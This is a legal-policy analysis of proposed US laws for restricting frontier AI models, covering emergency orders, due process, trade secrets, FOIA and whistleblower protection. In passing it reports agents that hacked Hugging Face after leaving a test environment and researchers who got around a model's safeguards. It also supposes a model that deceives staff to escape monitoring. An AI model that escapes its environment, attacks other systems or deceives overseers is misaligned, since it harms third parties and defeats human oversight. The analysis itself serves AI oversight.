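The FRONTIER Act would allow federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order. A developer could sue to stop an official from restricting a model on that ground by any other means.

The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models are a useful test of this clause. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Anthropic said the Commerce Department imposed them after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

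Under the FRONTIER Act, the legality of those controls would depend on the department's reasons. The clause applies only if a restriction rests wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could therefore avoid the bill's hearing and time limits by citing a serious national security threat that fell short of a catastrophe and using export law instead.

Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities, but that might block ordinary controls on sending weights to hostile governments. A narrower fix would leave controls on foreign transfers alone and apply the clause to any action that, in practice, takes a model away from American users.

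### Other ways to stop a model

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu (D-Calif.), would give a similar power to the homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It would cover a system only if the computing power to develop it cost more than $100 million and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A model used only internally would therefore not qualify.

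The secretary may act only after an incident has occurred. Some of the listed incidents are grave, such as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage, but others may be trivial. Read literally, the definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" covers a shopping agent that pursues a discount nobody asked for, because its developer and operator did not intend that goal. The secretary's response must be proportionate, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires a very large risk but no incident.

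Lieu introduced the bill days after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but it may not cover that hack. The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the incident took place during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. Adding a sentence to the definition would avoid this dispute.

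The Kill Switch Act is more practical than the FRONTIER Act in one respect. It would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems and, after an order, to preserve the weights and operating records for investigators.

| Measure | Trigger | Duration | First court review | Penalty for defiance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 ban | Failure to meet a request | Until the company complies | No special rule | At least $1 million a day |
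| FRONTIER Act emergency order | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | After the final order | Up to $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| Kill Switch Act order | An incident that has occurred | No limit | Immediately, in the D.C. Circuit | Up to $20 million a day |
| S. 5616 prohibition | Insufficiently mitigated risk found in a review | No limit | No special rule | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |

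The Kill Switch Act has the highest fines, but the homeland security secretary would impose them after an in-house hearing. This procedure is probably unconstitutional under Jarkesy unless the company can refuse to pay and have a jury decide the case.

S. 5616 came closest to a licensing system. Its office had to explain any prohibition and give the developer technical feedback. The developer could then ask for a second review and appeal to the commerce secretary. The initial review, second review and appeal could each take 90 days, so the department's final decision could take 270 days, longer than many models stay at the frontier.

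The Senate draft reported in September would also have let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan reports that a company could have challenged the decision in federal court, but that negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have.

Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act includes corrective orders, which are a useful step between a fine and a shutdown because the company can repair the model while customers keep using it. But if the regulator must first identify a fault in the model, a company can prevent an order by refusing review. The orders would work much better against such companies if denying access counted as a fault.

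### Political misuse and delay

Supporters of these powers argue that fines cannot stop a determined company, and the amounts of the fines in the bills largely support this. Fines can also come years after the violation, as in the FCC's location data case, while a model can hack another company in days.

Some critics think the FRONTIER Act's power to stop a model is too narrow. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that under the bill "we can see a lot, but still only act on large events". It notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report involve no harm. If a developer reported that a model had deceived its staff to escape monitoring, the secretary would still have to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage before restricting the model.

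But a power broad enough to cover small events would also be easier to abuse. The president can fire the commerce secretary at will. The secretary must consult the Under Secretary before acting, but appoints the Under Secretary and can ignore the advice. S. 5616 would at least have required the Senate to confirm the official who decided whether to prohibit a model.

Suppose the secretary blocks a launch because the company's chief executive has criticized the president. The secretary issues a provisional order, lets it run for as long as the bill allows and never issues a final one. Congress must receive a copy within three days, but the bill requires only final orders to be published. No court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, so the company could never get ordinary review. At $9.25 million a day, 45 days would cost the company about $416 million, and the bill provides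 no compensation.

The bill lets courts hear claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. A claim of political retaliation doesn't quite fit those words, because it attacks how the secretary used the power. A court would probably hear it anyway, because the Supreme Court held in Webster v. Doe (1988) that Congress must speak very clearly to bar a constitutional claim. But a company whose only complaint was that the secretary had no evidence could not go to court.

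The best fix would be to let a judge review a provisional order within about seven days, asking only whether the secretary has some real evidence of the risk. The order could stay in force until the judge ruled, so the review would do little to reduce safety.

Officials can also misuse the power by failing to use it. The secretary may ignore an IVO's referral of an imminent catastrophic risk without explanation. Under Heckler v. Chaney (1985), courts generally do not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Congress could require the secretary to answer each referral in writing within a few days, with a copy to the relevant committees.

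These dangers are not a reason to prefer the present system. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the administration's unpublished framework covers or who has access to it. The FRONTIER Act at least requires written reasons, a hearing and a time limit.

Shutting down a model can also be dangerous if hospitals or power companies depend on it. The Kill Switch Act requires the homeland security secretary to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing shutdown rules. The FRONTIER Act allows exemptions for particular users but does not require the commerce secretary to consider them. It should require this, because a hasty order could cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

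### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. An order that stops a company from using or selling its own model would almost certainly be such a deprivation. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), the Supreme Court set out three factors for deciding how much process the government must provide: the importance of the private interest, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of providing those safeguards.

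The government normally has to give notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but emergencies are an exception. In North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it considered rotten without holding a hearing first, since the owner could sue afterward. The closest precedent is Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining (1981), in which the Court upheld the interior secretary's power to halt dangerous mining immediately. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief, and the secretary had to answer within five days.

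The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern. The commerce secretary may skip prior notice only when there is no time for it, and a decision must follow within 30 days of the company's application. In FDIC v. Mallen (1988), the Supreme Court accepted up to 90 days between a suspended bank official's request for a hearing and the decision. But a grand jury had already indicted the official, which gave the Court some assurance that the suspension was not baseless. An IVO's referral could provide similar assurance about a model, but an order issued without a referral would be easier to challenge.

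The company would also need to know the evidence against it. In 2012, President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its interest in wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. Two years later, the federal appeals court in Washington held that due process entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it before losing its property.

The FRONTIER Act goes further than that ruling by entitling the developer to "all information on which the Secretary relied", with no exception for secrets. If the evidence came from a spy in a foreign hacking group, the secretary would have to reveal it or make the case without it. An exception for classified evidence should come with an unclassified summary for the company and full access for the judge.

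The Kill Switch Act is harder to defend. It requires no notice before an order, even if the incident is over and the company has already fixed the cause. The company has 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary does not respond within five days, the request is denied. The bill does not provide a hearing on the order or a right to see the evidence. Immediate access to the appeals court helps, but judges there review a written record and do not hear witnesses, so the company might never get to question the government's account of what its model did.

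An automatic ban raises a different due process problem. Congress can ban a whole class of conduct without hearing from each company, but whether the March company has met the Energy Department's requests is a question about one company. S. 2938 gives it no way to get an official answer before June 15, so it would have to either launch and risk penalties of at least $1 million a day or hold the model back and sue. If the law required the department to certify compliance within ten days of a request and allowed a quick appeal to a court, the company would get a hearing before the ban did most of its damage.

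## Keeping submitted trade secrets from the public and from rivals

A company that complies with a review law gives outsiders information that its rivals would pay for. Once an agency holds the March model's weights, a rival could request them under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. An official could also leak them, or another agency could use them for its own purposes. The rival's request would almost certainly fail under existing law, but the penalties for leaks are modest, and the law does little to limit how the government itself uses a model.

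### What counts as a trade secret

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) for trade secret law, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful, so a rival that works out a training method by itself has not stolen it.

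| Material | Is it a trade secret? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unless the company has published them | The company must have guarded its copies |
| Training data | Usually, as a collection | Many of the individual documents are public |
| Code | Mostly | Some of it may come from open-source software |
| Training methods | Yes, including records of what failed | Rivals may discover the same methods |
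| Safety test results | Sometimes | Their value to a rival may lie only in embarrassing the company |

The definition expressly includes compilations, which helps protect training data. Most of the March model's 40 trillion tokens may come from public web pages, but a rival would learn a lot from seeing which pages the company kept and how often it repeated each one.

Training methods are harder to contain because people can remember them. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, says that facts an employee memorizes at work can be trade secrets, but distinguishes them from the employee's personal skills. An evaluator who learns that a certain training trick works may find it difficult to separate that knowledge from their own skills in a later job.

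Safety test results are the least certain case. If a test showed that the March model readily helps users break into hospital networks, a rival could not use that fact to build a better model, but could use it to win customers. In 2016 Congress changed the definition of a trade secret to refer to people who could profit from the "disclosure or use" of information. Read literally, this wording could make any damaging fact a trade secret, since a competitor can usually profit from publicizing it. A court would probably resist that reading. Congress could settle the matter by providing that results on required safety tests are not trade secrets, while the test questions and any instructions for defeating a model's safeguards may stay confidential.

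### Officials who leak

The Trade Secrets Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorizes the disclosure. Offenders face up to a year in prison, a fine or both, and must lose their jobs. The maximum fine for an individual is usually $100,000, or 0.1 percent of the cost of training a $100 million model, but a court can impose up to twice the offender's gain or the victim's loss. Prosecutors must prove that the employee knew the information was confidential, according to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived Department of Justice manual.

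Someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a rival can get up to 10 years in prison under a law separate from the Trade Secrets Act. The Act therefore matters most for leaks made for other reasons, such as to embarrass the developer.

The Act also does not cover many of the people who would see a model. It covers a few outsiders, including private-sector workers on formal assignment to an agency, but not the staff of an IVO or a state attorney general. Read literally, it applies only to people who are federal employees when they make the disclosure. It would not cover an evaluator who left the NSA on Friday and told a new employer, a rival developer, about the March model on Monday. The model's developer could still sue the evaluator under trade secret law for breaking a duty of secrecy, but the rival would already know the secret.

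The Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown (1979) that private parties cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act itself. A developer can still ask a court to stop an agency from releasing information in violation of the Act, which helps if the agency plans to publish the information but not if someone leaks it.

### When a rival files a FOIA request

An agency must release a record on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. If the requester sues, the agency has the burden of justifying its refusal, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* explains.

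FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone else. The Department of Justice notes in its guide to the exemption that one influential court ruling gave "trade secret" a narrower meaning under FOIA than the traditional one. The difference seldom matters, because information that fails the narrower test can still qualify as confidential commercial information.

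In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier for the government to withhold confidential business information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each store received from food stamps. Before the ruling, the government usually had to show that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

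Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues New Guidance on Exemption 4* points out that the Court did not say what kind of assurance is enough. The Court also left open whether an assurance is necessary. *DOJ Issues FOIA Exemption 4 Guidance Following Argus Leader*, an article by the law firm Crowell, reports that the Justice Department treats customary privacy as essential but does not currently require an assurance at the time of submission. A review law should include one anyway, because a later administration could change the guidance. A clear promise may also strengthen a developer's claim for compensation if the government breaks it.

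Exemption 4 would easily protect unpublished weights, code and training methods. It is less certain to protect test results, because they would have to count as "commercial". In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that information does not become commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. A developer would have a good argument that results describing the product it sells are commercial, but a weaker one for a report that its staff switched off a monitoring system.

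The US Senate bill S. 2938 has no clause on FOIA, confidentiality or trade secrets, so developers would have to rely on these general rules. The bill requires the Energy Department to offer classified testing, and classified information has its own FOIA exemption, but the bill does not make everything a company submits classified. It also calls for independent outside assessments but places no duty of secrecy on the assessors.

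S. 5061, the U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, has two careful confidentiality clauses, but neither covers the model weights that the bill sends to the NSA. One protects voluntary reports of AI incidents, and the other protects information shared under a program on foreign threats. Both cite the correct FOIA exemption, override state disclosure laws and preserve trade secret protection.

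The omission probably matters less for the NSA than it would for other agencies. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities, and courts have long accepted that law as a ground for refusing FOIA requests. But the bill's test-bed would also be open to suppliers of critical infrastructure software, including Microsoft, which builds its own frontier models. The bill limits what researchers may publish about proprietary information, but the NSA's director has yet to write the terms that would determine whether participants may use what they learn in their own products.

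### The FRONTIER Act's FOIA clause

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, contains its own exemption, which is meant to remove the uncertainty. It would make assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under the section on IVOs "exempt from disclosure under section 552 of title 5", which is FOIA. The clause relies on FOIA's Exemption 3, which lets agencies withhold records that another federal statute protects.

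The Department of Justice explains in its guide to Exemption 3 that a law enacted after October 28, 2009 must specifically cite the exemption's own paragraph, section 552(b)(3), to qualify. The FRONTIER Act cites only section 552, so its drafters seem to have missed this rule. They may have borrowed their wording from the older law on foreign-investment reviews, which uses similar language and predates the rule.

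Appeals courts disagree about what happens when Congress leaves out the citation that the 2009 rule requires. Both leading cases concern a budget clause that barred the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives from spending money to disclose data on guns traced in criminal investigations. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that the clause did not qualify under Exemption 3 because it lacked the citation. No party had disputed that the 2009 rule applied, and the court declined to decide whether one Congress can bind a later one in this way because nobody had raised the point in time. A dissenting judge would have applied the later budget clause as written.

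The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result a year earlier. It concluded that the budget clause must have effect "regardless of the specific-citation requirement", as quoted in the Department of Justice's summary of *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF* (2020).

The Second Circuit's reasoning is stronger, because an ordinary statute cannot stop a later Congress from passing a different one. The FRONTIER Act's clause is also clearer than the gun clause, since it names FOIA and uses the word "exempt". Most courts would probably accept it. But a requester can sue in the district where they live, so a journalist in San Francisco could sue where the Ninth Circuit's ruling applies. Adding "(b)(3)" after "552" would avoid the dispute.

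A larger problem is how much the clause leaves out. It covers only what the Under Secretary receives under the section on IVOs, so it does not protect:

- the unredacted copies of transparency reports and safety frameworks that developers must file
- reports on safety incidents and on risks from internal use
- assessment materials that a developer or IVO gives to the Attorney General
- an IVO's emergency referral to the commerce secretary
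- evidence that a developer submits to contest an emergency order

The first item on that list defeats the purpose of redaction. Suppose the March company removes a description of its training method from a public report. It must then send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, which would have no special protection from FOIA requests. Exemption 4 should cover the method, but officials might have to defend each passage in court.

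The bill requires the Under Secretary to limit access to incident and internal-risk reports to staff who need them. That requirement is unlikely to count under Exemption 3 because, according to the Department of Justice guide, the statute must deal explicitly with disclosure to the public. A single clause covering everything submitted under the Act, with the right citation, would be shorter than the present clause and protect more information.

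### What a developer may black out

The FRONTIER Act has two sets of redaction rules. A developer may redact transparency reports, frameworks and audits to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or its methods of preventing risk, or to comply with the law. The grounds for redacting IVO reports are similar, except that privacy replaces legal compliance and a redaction must be "reasonably necessary". In both cases the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

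Suppose an IVO's report on the March company contains four findings:

- The model solved 31 of 40 hacking tasks.
- It acquired this skill through a new form of reinforcement learning.
- Its safety filter misses dangerous requests in one rare language.
- An engineer, whom the report names, switched off monitoring during a test.

The company could remove the details of the training method as a trade secret. It could also remove the engineer's name and, at least until it had repaired the filter, the name of the language. It should have to publish the rest, including that the monitoring was off. The score is the most likely subject of a dispute. The company might argue that publishing it would show criminals which model to use, but buyers and hospital security teams would want that information too.

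If officials think a redaction in an IVO report goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days of a request and may read the original in private. Only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General and state attorneys general who have opted in can make the request, so a journalist or a customer would have to persuade one of them. The bill gives the Under Secretary no express power to order a corrected version. The Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the publication rule by publishing a report with improper redactions, but an order to republish within ten days would be faster.

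The bill provides no such review for transparency reports, frameworks or audits, and does not require redactions in them to be reasonably necessary. The Under Secretary may write standards for the justifications, which could partly make up for these omissions. The rules on audits also conflict, because the published audit falls under two clauses. One gives the Under Secretary access to an audit report with redactions, while the other requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form.

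### Copies for the states and Congress

Each additional recipient makes a leak more likely and may subject the material to another set of disclosure laws. State attorneys general can opt in to receive developers' incident and internal-risk reports. The FRONTIER Act is contradictory about IVO reports. It requires developers to send the states the redacted version, but a separate subsection lets the states opt in to receive the unredacted assessment reports.

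The federal FOIA exemption will not protect a full report sent to a state, because FOIA does not apply to state agencies. Each state has its own public records law, with its own rules on trade secrets. A rival could send the same request to every state that had opted in, and would need only one of them to release the report by mistake. The bill provides for secure transmission to the states but has no rule for what happens after the reports arrive.

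Congress could copy the language of S. 5061, which exempts the information it protects from state, local and tribal disclosure laws. States could still enforce the FRONTIER Act without holding every technical detail. An attorney general investigating a missed deadline needs the dates and signed statements, and can ask for more once there is a reason to.

Congress is harder to restrict. FOIA does not authorize agencies to withhold information from it, and the Constitution protects members from being sued or prosecuted for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Sen. Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. The practical answer is to send committees only what they need for oversight. Under the FRONTIER Act, committees receive emergency orders in unclassified form as far as possible. These orders must describe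 the danger but need not explain how the company trained the model. A confidential annex for business information would help when the danger is hard to describe without such details.

### How much the public should see

Developers have good reasons to want secrecy. A detailed report on how a model helps people build weapons could help someone build one. A company may also search less thoroughly for problems if it has to publish what it finds, although a law that has outsiders run the tests would partly correct for that.

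But if nothing is public, outsiders cannot tell whether an IVO is lenient toward the developer that pays it, or whether officials treat similar models differently. The senators who complained in August about opaque standards could make the same complaint about a mandatory system that published no results. Federal law already balances these interests in very different ways in other industries.

| System | What stays secret | What becomes public |
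|---|---|---|
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Business information that the company can justify withholding, normally for ten years | Health and safety studies, apart from certain details of manufacturing and mixtures |
| Drug applications | Manufacturing methods, and usually the whole application while it is pending | Safety and effectiveness data after approval |
| Foreign-investment reviews | Nearly everything the companies file | Very little |

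The chemicals law is the best source for rules on redaction. A company must claim secrecy when it submits the information, and for many kinds of information it must explain why release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Environmental Protection Agency must review most claims about chemical identity and a sample of the others. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again. Above all, a company generally cannot keep secret a study showing that its chemical is harmful.

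Ten years of confidentiality would be far too long for AI training methods. In December 2016, nobody had published the transformer, the design underlying today's large language models. Three years would protect most of a method's commercial value. Weights need a different rule because an old model can still be dangerous if malicious people obtain it, and public oversight does not require releasing the weights.

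Drug law is most useful as a guide to when a reviewer should publish. The Food and Drug Administration usually does not confirm that an application exists unless the company has already disclosed the application. After the agency approves a new drug, it publishes much of the evidence behind the decision. An AI reviewer could keep quiet about the March model until June 15 and then publish its results. A model that the company uses only internally has no launch date, so the law should set a date for publishing the results, perhaps 90 days after the review ends.

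The confidentiality rule for foreign investment reviews suits model weights, code and training data. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, may not publish what companies file, but it may share the filings with Congress, courts and, for security purposes, other governments. Applying this rule to the entire model review would be a mistake, because the public would have to take the government's word that a model was safe.

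The chemicals law treats contractors who receive confidential information, and their staff, as federal employees under its criminal penalty. A similar clause for IVOs, their subcontractors and state officials would also repair the Trade Secrets Act and put everyone who handles the March model's secrets under one rule. The FRONTIER Act already makes subcontractors follow an IVO's confidentiality duties, but it sets no criminal penalty for breaking them.

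### What else the government may do with a model

Most of these protections restrict disclosure, so they would not stop an agency from keeping the March model and using it. The NSA could test the model for three weeks under S. 5061 and then use the same weights to break into foreign networks. The Energy Department could run the model for its own research without paying for it. Federal trade secret law would not help the company much, because it exempts otherwise lawful government activity.

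None of the three bills forbids this. Under S. 5061, companies that receive intelligence through the bill's threat-sharing program may use it solely to counter malicious foreign activity against AI supply chains. The bill sets no matching limit on how the government uses the weights it receives.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 set similar limits, allowing the government to use threat information from companies only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and preventing serious harm. A review law could restrict the use of submitted models to testing, enforcement and defense against the dangers that the tests reveal. It should also bar agencies from training other models on a submitted model's outputs and from passing what they learn to a contractor that competes with the developer. An agency that wanted to use the model for anything else could buy access as a customer.

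The limit on secondary use should still let officials act on what they find. If a reviewer discovers evidence of a crime, or a flaw in software that hospitals use, the law should let the reviewer report it, which a blanket ban would prevent.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Reviewers often depend on employees to tell them where to look. Since 2016, section 1833 of the federal criminal code has protected some of those employees from trade secret claims. A person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, has no civil or criminal liability under federal or state trade secret law. The section also protects disclosures in court filings under seal.

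A private evaluator is not a government official. The section does cover disclosures made "indirectly" to an official, so an engineer who confided in an IVO could argue that the IVO was going to report to the Under Secretary. Relying on that argument would be a considerable risk. The immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, and much dangerous conduct is legal. It does not prevent a company from firing the engineer.

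An employee's job can depend on these limits. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

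The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests first. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

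The public evidence does not show which account is right. OpenAI has not described the information involved, and Chan does not report any trade secret claim against the researchers. But if an employee in Korbak's position gave an evaluator a trade secret, section 1833 would probably not protect the employee, even if the employee could safely have told the Commerce Department the same thing. This gap matters under the FRONTIER Act because its IVOs are private organizations.

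The Act has no whistleblower clause. The Attorney General could argue that firing an engineer for a candid answer denies the IVO its right of access to staff. A court might disagree, especially if the company said it had fired the engineer for sharing more than the IVO requested. State law only partly fills the gap. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety employees who report serious dangers to state or federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive protected reports.

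Congress could extend the immunity to confidential disclosures to a licensed IVO or a required auditor, and forbid retaliation for them. The protection should cover disclosures by people who reasonably believe a model poses a catastrophic risk, even if no one has broken the law.

OpenAI's insistence on trust is still partly justified. METR has studied both OpenAI and Anthropic, and an IVO might also work for several rivals, so an employee who handed over a complete training method could do real damage, even with good motives. The immunity could therefore cover only what an evaluator reasonably needs to understand the danger, and exclude weights. An engineer could then safely tell an IVO that monitoring had been off during a test, and show it the logs, without permission from the manager who switched it off.

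## Constitutional limits on compelled disclosure

A developer may argue that the Constitution entitles it to refuse to submit its model. The most relevant provisions are the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation; the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable searches; and the First, which protects a right not to speak. The usual remedy for a taking is compensation, so a takings claim rarely lets a developer withhold its model. A search claim can delay a badly designed demand until a judge has reviewed it. Speech claims are mainly a risk to rules that require developers to publish information.

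### Takings: Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

The leading case on trade secrets is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had to submit health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could register and sell its pesticides. It had spent more than $23.6 million producing the data. Federal law let the EPA use the data when considering rivals' applications and release much of it to the public. Monsanto argued that both practices took its property.

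The Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them that way. Their value lies in the owner's ability to exclude others, so publication destroys the property even though the owner can still use the information. But the government does not always owe compensation. The Court asked what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data. The answer depended on the submission date because Congress had rewritten the pesticide law in 1972 and 1978.

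| Date of submission | What the pesticide law promised | Is disclosure, or use for a rival's application, a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Secrecy and exclusive use for data designated as trade secrets | Yes, unless the company receives adequate compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and compensation, with most safety data open to the public | No |

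Monsanto knew the terms that took effect in October 1978 and accepted them so it could sell its products. The Court wrote that such an exchange "can hardly be called a taking" if the terms are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. A company that valued its secrets more than its American sales could choose to sell only abroad.

For the oldest data, the only possible promise of secrecy was the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law on disclosures by officials. The Court held that the Act does not guarantee confidentiality. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that a criminal penalty gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 promise did. She found it strange that a company with good lawyers could rely on a promise only if it appeared in the pesticide law itself. Her argument is hard to answer, but the majority's rule still stands, so AI developers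 cannot base a takings claim on the Trade Secrets Act alone.

Even a successful claim would not have stopped the EPA from using or disclosing the data. A lower court had forbidden both under the disputed provisions, but the Supreme Court set that order aside because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterward under the Tucker Act, the general law on money claims against the federal government. A developer that objects to a federal review would therefore normally have to submit its model first and sue for compensation later.

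### Stating the terms in advance

Under Monsanto, a review law should state its confidentiality terms before anyone submits anything. The US Senate bill S. 2938 has no such terms, much like the pesticide law before 1972. Without them, the government would be less likely to owe compensation if the Energy Department published the March company's training method, because the company would struggle to show that it had a right to expect secrecy. But the lack of terms also gives the company a strong reason to go to court before handing anything over.

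A promise of secrecy has the opposite effect. Suppose a law guarantees three years of secrecy for training methods, and the March company submits its method in 2028. If the government published the method in 2029, that would probably be a taking, and the government might owe the company the market value the secret had lost. Publishing it in 2032 would not be a taking, because the company knew the guarantee lasted only three years. Congress could still change the terms, but to avoid paying, it would have to apply the change only to later submissions.

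The statute should specify which information stays secret and for how long, who may use it and for what purpose, and what the reviewer will publish. It should also say what happens after a leak. Courts normally treat only authorized government acts as takings, so if a rogue official sold a company's weights, the company might get no compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

Lawyers disagree about when to measure a company's expectations. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court used the date of submission. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, uses the law in force when the company developed the information. On that view, a law that covers older models is more vulnerable to challenge. A cautious drafter would apply any duty to publish technical details only to models whose training begins after enactment. A duty to submit information confidentially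 can safely cover older models, because information remains a trade secret if the recipient must keep it confidential.

### Is permission to sell a benefit?

Monsanto disclosed its trade secrets in return for a registration. A developer could argue it gets nothing comparable, because it can already sell its model without the government's permission.

Tobacco companies won with a similar argument in *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (First Circuit, 2002). A Massachusetts law required them to list each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued before submitting anything. The appeals court blocked the law, but its three judges split three ways (Holland & Knight, 2004), so the reasoning carries less weight than the result.

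In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella weighed three factors that courts use for most regulatory takings: the owner's reasonable expectations, the economic impact and the character of the government's action. The companies had some reason to expect secrecy, and brands such as Marlboro were worth billions of dollars. The character of the government's action decided the case, because publication would have destroyed the secrets while the state had to show only that it might benefit public health. Torruella noted that Texas collected similar lists but kept trade secrets confidential, and that the companies had complied there without complaint.

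Torruella then rejected Massachusetts's claim that it was offering a fair exchange. Monsanto's registration had come with a period of exclusive use and a system for licensing data. Massachusetts offered only the chance to sell a legal product, which he compared to building on one's own land.

In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it physically takes, just as it must for land. A federal program required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one year, without guaranteed payment. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the department fined them about $680,000. The Court also held that the government could not treat access to the raisin market as a benefit given in return for the crop. It distinguished Monsanto in one sentence, on the ground that raisins are a healthy snack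 and not dangerous pesticides.

The Hornes could raise a takings defense against their fine because the raisin law had closed off the usual suit for compensation. The Court also canceled the fine, which might encourage a developer to refuse review and then challenge the penalty. A review law should expressly preserve Tucker Act suits so that a developer cannot use the same defense.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025) is much more favorable to the government. Since 2018, Oregon has required drug companies to explain certain price increases. The state may publish trade secrets from those reports if the public interest requires it, but it had not done so when the court ruled. The court rejected the industry's claim that every such publication would be a taking. It reasoned that companies in a heavily regulated industry should expect disclosure rules,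 and that the ability to sell drugs in Oregon is a benefit they can decline.

Torruella's view and the Ninth Circuit's are hard to reconcile. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is also somewhat circular, since each new regulation makes the next one easier to defend. The Supreme Court may settle the matter in the same case, now called PhRMA v. O'Day. One of the petition's two questions is whether companies in highly regulated industries categorically lack reasonable expectations of keeping their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). On June 22 the Court asked the federal government for its views, which it does in about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*, 2026). Morgan, a lawyer at the business-friendly Washington Legal Foundation, wants the Court to take the case and reverse.

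The government would have a good argument that it can require disclosure as a condition of selling a model that helps people break into hospital networks, because such a model is dangerous, like the pesticides in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto and unlike the raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture. Its argument would be weaker for a harmless model that happens to exceed 10^26 operations.

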